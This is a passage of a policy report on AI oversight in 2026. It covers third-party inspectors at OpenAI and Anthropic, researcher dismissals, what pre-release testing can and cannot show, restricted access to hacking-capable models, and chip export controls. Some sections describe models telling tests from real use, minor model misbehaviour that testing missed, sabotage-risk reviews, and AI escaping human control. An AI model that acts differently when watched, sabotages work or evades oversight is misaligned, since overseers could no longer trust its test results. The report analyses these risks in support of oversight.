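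| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three inspectors can tell the public if redactions affected their work. Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI granted or refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

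METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

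Other critics focus on inspectors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of inspection, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it is hard to see why inspectors looking for things the company has missed should need its permission to talk to the people most likely to know about them.

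Anthropic's broader arrangement soon showed that inspectors can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a report that METR published on November 5. Over eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

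This information was valuable to a government worried about AI that speeds up its own development, and no test of a finished model could have provided it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

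Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For the review of the risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than the ones it described in October. METR's team had started work in August, before the October announcement, which might explain the difference. When Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee, asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give his committee the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, argues in the company's December 4 reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

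Her reason is serious, since publishing how to speed up AI development could make the race worse. But it is a less convincing reason to keep the evidence from officials, who could read it in confidence. A legislature that wants to see the evidence would need the legal power to demand it and a secure way to handle it.

Anthropic compares its inspectors to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't send them away. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

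METR has some protection against financial pressure. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their employees. It is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK institute. METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is further evidence of independence. Its lack of authority is the stronger objection, because a company can make even a perfectly independent inspector leave.

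### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees willing to speak openly. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

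OpenAI accuses the three of a "breach of trust". It says an investigation found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and it told Fortune that it found a pattern of misconduct. It denies that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published details of the violations.

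The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and objects that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never removed it, though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and warned that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

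Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who may share them, and an employee can break those rules while doing important safety work. But OpenAI's account is too vague for others to check, while Korbak and Wang made specific claims that the company could rebut. The fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR has not come true, since METR was among the four organizations it chose in November.

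The dismissals may still make inspection harder. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know what is safe to tell an inspector, and may say nothing. CSIS finds that most of the measures it compares protect whistleblowers, but New York's law does not. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so a state that wants to rely on private inspectors should probably add them.

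### What a passed test cannot show

If a model helps a tester build a weapon, the result is alarming however the test was designed. A reassuring result is much harder to interpret because the testers may have missed a dangerous capability.

Testers may not have tried the right task, or may not have tried it often enough. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials. Testers can then be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If users make 10 million similar requests a day, the model could still fail almost 30,000 times a day. Even that bound applies only if the trials resemble real use. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test may not carry over.

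A test result can also go out of date, because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. A model that couldn't complete a dangerous task in March might complete it in June with software that didn't exist during the test. Governments therefore have reason to repeat tests after release, as CAISI's agreements allow.

Important evidence about a model's risks can be missing before release, as METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that this model would sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk of its misbehavior leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An official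 deciding before release would not have that evidence.

Better testing will reduce some of these problems, but the science is still young. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is an agreed standard to audit against, so she wants companies to show their evidence, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards. By that measure, the redactions in METR's November report are a setback, however good the inspectors' judgment was.

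A test before release can't protect anyone from a model that the company never intends to release. Mehta considers internal models among the least regulated, even though companies often use their most capable versions internally first. California's quarterly summaries cover some of this risk, but the developer writes them. Transluce will examine at least one of OpenAI's internal models this winter, but its agreement forbids it to publish the results. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement doesn't provide for sending them to a government.

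## How can access to a dangerous model be restricted, and does it work?

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can still let some people use the model for some purposes. They use it through an interface that the developer controls and never hold a copy of the weights. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this general approach its name.

Shevlane points out that a file of weights is both information and a tool. A developer can't publish part of the information and expect people to use the tool only for good. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it, so users had a useless chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them a working one. An interface gives users the tool without the information.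 Laboratories that print DNA to order work in much the same way, because they keep the printer and can screen each order.

Shevlane calls rules about who may use a model, and for what, "use controls". These have little value unless the developer also stops users from retraining the model or building an unrestricted copy. Researchers have tried to get similar control over models that run on customers' own machines, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane considers this difficult because the developer can't see what happens on someone else's computer.

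### Vetting, tiers and monitoring

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, combines most of these controls. Anthropic's filters block a lot of hacking work for ordinary customers. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
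| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security testing firm must also provide evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which had already helped select users in July.

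These checks catch impostors well, but they reveal much less about what a particular employee might do. Anthropic asks organizations in the upper tiers to attest that they run background checks, so it partly relies on their word. Nationality is also harder to check for a company account than for a person with a passport, because the developer may have verified the business and the applicant but not everyone who uses the account. Anthropic cut off everyone's access in June to avoid problems complying with the government's order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by RUSI, a British defense think tank.

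Some evidence suggests that the tiers work as intended. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 hacking tasks. For a user outside the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. The filters therefore separated the tiers well on these tasks, but the test doesn't show how well they would withstand determined attempts to bypass them. A Red Team user also has essentially the model's full hacking ability, so safety at that level depends on choosing the right people and monitoring what they do.

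Anthropic monitors members by keeping records of their activity, though some organizations are exempt for internal work. If it sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Withdrawing access can stop an attack from continuing but can't undo the harm already done. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. RUSI notes that the group used a commercially available model and added its own software.

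A safer option is to give people the model's results without letting them use it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes letting approved security companies use its models on behalf of clients who don't have direct access. Both arrangements reach many more organizations than direct access could. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so someone still has to check that customers own the code they submit.

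### Protecting the weights

Someone who has stolen the weights can bypass all of these controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

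One useful defense against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, because the weights are such a large file. Suppose they take up two terabytes and the computers can send out at most one gigabyte an hour. That is plenty for text answers to many customers, but a thief would need 2,000 hours, or almost twelve weeks, to copy the weights over the network. This gives the company time to notice. However, the limit also slows the company's own researchers when they need to move models, and it doesn't stop an employee who can walk out with a disk.

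Attackers may not need a model's weights if they can get into an account. Just Security mentions reports from April 2026 that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models, which is a bad sign for a program meant to keep Mythos within a small group. Such access is still much less serious than theft of the weights, because a company can shut intruders out of its own system.

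### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It chose organizations whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many people.

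In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Existing members moved into the Specialized Access tier in October.

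OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and aimed from the start to reach more people. Sam Altman wanted to work with "as many companies as possible", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Daybreak to Counter Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anyone can apply, but OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion resembles Anthropic's preference for widely used software, but leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Approved users get Daybreak Blue for general defensive work, and must qualify separately for Daybreak Red, which is for work such as penetration testing.

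OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June the company also had agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and ENISA. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) in a month. That is heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks became.

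### What the defenders found

Anthropic's May update on Glasswing says that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. The Hacker News reports that more than 33,000 of these were serious. The partner count comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

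Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. When Anthropic published its May update, open-source developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic expected more patches soon but conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and some developers had asked it to slow down.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence seems to contradict this, since the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Some of the secrecy is also reasonable, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. But it forces the public to rely on Anthropic's own account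 of a program that is also very good publicity for the company.

In its own count in November, the security company VulnCheck reported that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as minor flaws.

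These figures are bad, but they don't cover most of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger includes only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The ledger probably also misses some open-source fixes, because VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed.

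VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, since attackers had exploited only two of the 442. That may be right, but attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders had found and repaired the dangerous ones in time, so we can't tell from this number whether the program was pointless or successful.

OpenAI's results fit the same pattern. Its Patch the Planet project, where experts check the model's findings before passing them on, identified 858 issues in 41 open-source projects. The experts produced 263 patches, and developers accepted 143, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Companies repairing their own code move faster. OpenAI reports that by June, reviewers had manually marked more than 70,000 findings from its code scanner as fixed. The main obstacle for open-source software is a shortage of people to review and repair it, which a better model only partly relieves.

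### How much a head start is worth

The case for giving defenders access first is that attackers will eventually have a similar model, and defenders can repair flaws before then. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders work and how long they have.

In an invented example, defenders discover 10,000 serious flaws on the first day and patch 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After one month 8,000 are still open, after two months 6,400, and after three months 5,120, or 51%. After 6.5 months the share still open is 0.8^6.5, or about 23%. The table shows how the result changes with the speed of patching.

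| Patched each month | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of remaining flaws | 86% | 72% |
| 20% | 51% | 23% |
| 40% | 22% | 4% |

The table's two periods roughly match how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the overall gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in cybersecurity is larger, at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, using earlier open models and different tests.

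For hacking, the relevant figure is the cybersecurity one. At 20% a month, the extra time more than halves the number of flaws left for attackers. Defenders might have a little longer than these figures suggest if they get a model well before the public does, as they did with Mythos. They might also have less, because a rival developer could release a similar closed model with weak safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

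The example is too optimistic in two ways. First, an attacker may need only one open flaw, and 23% of 10,000 would leave about 2,300 open. It therefore matters a lot whether defenders start with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software, which is a good argument for Anthropic's choice of members. Second, open-source developers appear to be fixing far fewer than 20% of flaws a month, since the ledger records only 15 fixes in eight weeks. This holds even if the ledger misses many fixes.

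A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can compare an open-source program's old and new code to see what the developers repaired, and AI now makes this cheap. So a defender who publishes a fix but takes weeks to distribute it may be helping attackers. Giving defenders a better model for finding flaws won't do much good unless they also get updates out faster.

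The argument that restricting access gives defenders a head start also applies mostly to software. If a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, defenders would have no patch to distribute, and developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than six months. Restricting such a model would still delay misuse, but defenders could do less with the extra time.

### The dispute over open weights

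Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users because open models are too close behind. Those models also have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI.

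Restricting Mythos could still have been useful, because a six-month delay is a real benefit if people use it. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that Anthropic's reason was to give the industry time to prepare. The program never depended on keeping the ability secret forever, though Uren is right that restricting access is a poor long-term plan.

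Governments could try to stop developers from publishing weights, but people have good reasons to want open models. Users can adapt these models to their own needs, which also makes collaboration easier, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Nobody can switch an open model off from abroad, and this argument became more persuasive after the June restrictions. RUSI warns that such restrictions push other countries toward open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI program, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

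An American ban on open weights would also do little about the open models closest to the frontier, because Chinese companies publish them. It would mainly remove the American alternatives. A more modest measure would have developers give defenders access to a new model for some months before publishing its weights. This would help when the model was the first open one with a dangerous ability, but it would delay release needlessly when users could already download an equally capable model. It would also have to cover Chinese developers, which no American regulator can require.

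### Who is left out

Glasswing had about 200 members by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. A town's water company may have the same vulnerable software as a large utility but nobody to repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to address this problem with subsidies. Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes OpenAI's promise of $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of essential services.

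A billion dollars could help many small defenders, and products that include a restricted model could reach even more. Poorer countries are harder to help this way. Every national government on OpenAI's June list was a rich American ally. RUSI adds that countries that can lose access suddenly have reason not to depend on it, however generous the offer.

Researchers often need to do exactly what the safeguards block. Under Anthropic's program, an independent researcher can get only Defense Access, the tier that blocked 46 of the 50 hacking tasks. Shevlane suggested letting outside researchers send the developer a tool for analyzing the model. The developer would run it and return the results without revealing the weights. This could work for some studies of a model's internals, but not for research where each test depends on the result of the last. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*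 (2024) recommends common rules for access across companies, so that research programs don't favor institutions that are already well off. According to RUSI, some security researchers still don't know what kind of access they have or how much freedom it gives them.

The selected companies also gain commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and take part in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs. A smaller competitor with equally good engineers could still lose customers because it didn't get the model. The usual reply is that large security companies protect the most people, which is true, but it also serves those companies' commercial interests. According to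 ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality agreements that had kept members from sharing what they found. Outsiders can now learn from those findings, though they still can't use the model.

Opening a model to everyone wouldn't necessarily spread power more evenly. Shevlane points out that an employee can't start using AI surveillance on the boss, even if both can download the same software. People who can use a model freely also have no say over how others use it. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children but leave the shops to check ages.

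This would make the choice of users more accountable, provided the government published its criteria and let excluded applicants appeal. Without those safeguards, officials could use the list against their critics. A company that Anthropic turns down can currently reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work. Eight months later, the two developers still run their own programs and largely decide who gets in.

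## How much can governments achieve by controlling chips and computing power?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their hacking models, but a Chinese developer can publish the weights of a similar model a few months later. Frontier training depends on specialized chips, and governments can influence who gets them. Controlling chips lets a government act earlier, even against developers who would never cooperate.

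In 2024, Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI by controlling chips and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold. Large clusters of chips are hard to conceal because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Few companies can make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares their supply chain with that for nuclear technology. Each of the controlled nuclear goods it considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

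These advantages apply mostly to training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. To contain a dangerous model that already exists, a government would have to watch even small clusters.

### How a compute threshold works

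California and the European Union use training compute to decide which models their disclosure laws cover. A developer can estimate it before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the others don't count.

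Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just under California's 10^26. California also counts later refinement such as reinforcement learning, so another 4 × 10^24 operations would make the model subject to its law.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If their methods become three times as efficient each year, the example changes like this:

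| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

Three is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which go up to 60. If the computing power needed for the same ability fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would drop below the EU's threshold within seven months.

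Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer, which doesn't count as training compute. Running the example model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem would take about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. A company could therefore get much better results on its hardest problems from a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute.

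Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Belfield expected the threshold to rise so that it would keep covering only the few largest models. Barnett wants to prevent the training of dangerous models, so his threshold would have to fall as training methods improve. As it fell, it would cover more harmless models and small companies, and it would become unworkable if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though he admits this would be hard to enforce.

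Governments can also regulate models' abilities directly, as Trump's June 2026 order does with its classified hacking test. According to Just Security, critics of S.B. 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, called compute the wrong proxy for risk. Belfield agrees that abilities would be the more direct measure, but officials often learn of them only after training or even release. Lawmakers can also base rules on the company, but revenue tests like California's and New York's, which spare startups, would miss a small company with a very efficient model. The EU's power to add smaller models could cover that case.

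Compute seems most useful as a first filter. It's a poor measure of danger, but officials can use it to decide which companies to question before there is a model to test.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed direction several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain chips outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would also require licenses for shipments to Chinese companies outside China, but it let data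 centers keep using the chips they already had.

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chip sales to China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions include that an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips and that the exports must not use up factory capacity needed for American customers.

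The main chip at issue was Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that favors strict controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

On November 19, 2026, the department tightened the rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license that an American competitor in the same city can avoid by filing the reports. The rule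 also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

### Rented chips and customer checks

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in another country, and until November American rules generally allowed this. A new rule requires a license to send chips to an overseas data center that will supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

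Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference for comparing AI chips, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, that many chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 operations and ten years to train the example model. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch anyone renting chips for frontier training.

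A customer might try to rent slightly less than this at each of a hundred data centers. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to work as a single system, so it would probably still cover training one model across all of them. But the customer has little reason to tell each data center's owner about the others.

This is why the rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers, similar to banks' "know your customer" checks. Before the rule, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that without such checks the government couldn't know how Chinese companies were using American chips or getting around the controls. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, found that cloud providers don't publish how much computing power they rent to China. American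 providers held around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, so even a small share of their capacity would matter a great deal to China.

The license requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States. Biden's order, since revoked, sought reports from American cloud companies on large training jobs for foreign customers. A general requirement that cloud companies identify customers who train large models is still a proposal.

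### Checks built into chips

Paper records can be false, so some researchers want the chips themselves to provide evidence. Belfield proposes starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, then adding records of each sale and random audits. Chips made later could report their location.

Location reporting could rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the puzzle, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go both ways. That rules out Beijing. Location checks would therefore help against smuggling, but they wouldn't prevent a customer in Beijing from renting the chip remotely.

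To detect hidden training, an auditor could send puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the customer's data or model. Ordinary work can also keep a chip busy, so a missed deadline would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

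Barnett warns that owners may find ways to defeat such monitoring. If governments didn't trust it, they might have to inspect everything that runs on the chips, or switch them off and let inspectors confirm they had no power. Chips with reliable monitoring would give rival states a much less intrusive way to check each other's compliance with limits on training.

### How far China is behind

The strongest evidence that the controls have had an effect is China's shortage of chips. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger had only 7% as much computing power. Other estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk help to put the two sites in proportion:

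| | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| Huawei's chip production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's chip production in 2026 | 23 million |
| Everything Chinese companies can use, including rented chips | about 2.8 million |

The Horinger study is also a good test of whether outsiders can detect computing power. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. They looked for water vapor and moving fans to tell which buildings were running, and inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales. They found the site's AI buildings easily, but their 90% range for its computing power was 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find a large data center, but inspectors would need to go inside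 to count the chips accurately.

Chip production, not electricity, limits China's computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a much smaller gap than the one in chip production. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's low chip output to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data, and to less advanced factories. Export controls affect both by keeping Chinese manufacturers from buying the best machines. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

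Chinese chipmakers are improving. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected measures in the company's own benchmarks. But a good chip design doesn't help much if China can't produce it in large numbers. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip until at least 2030.

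### Smuggling and its limits

Smugglers have moved a lot of chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade figures can't prove smuggling. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

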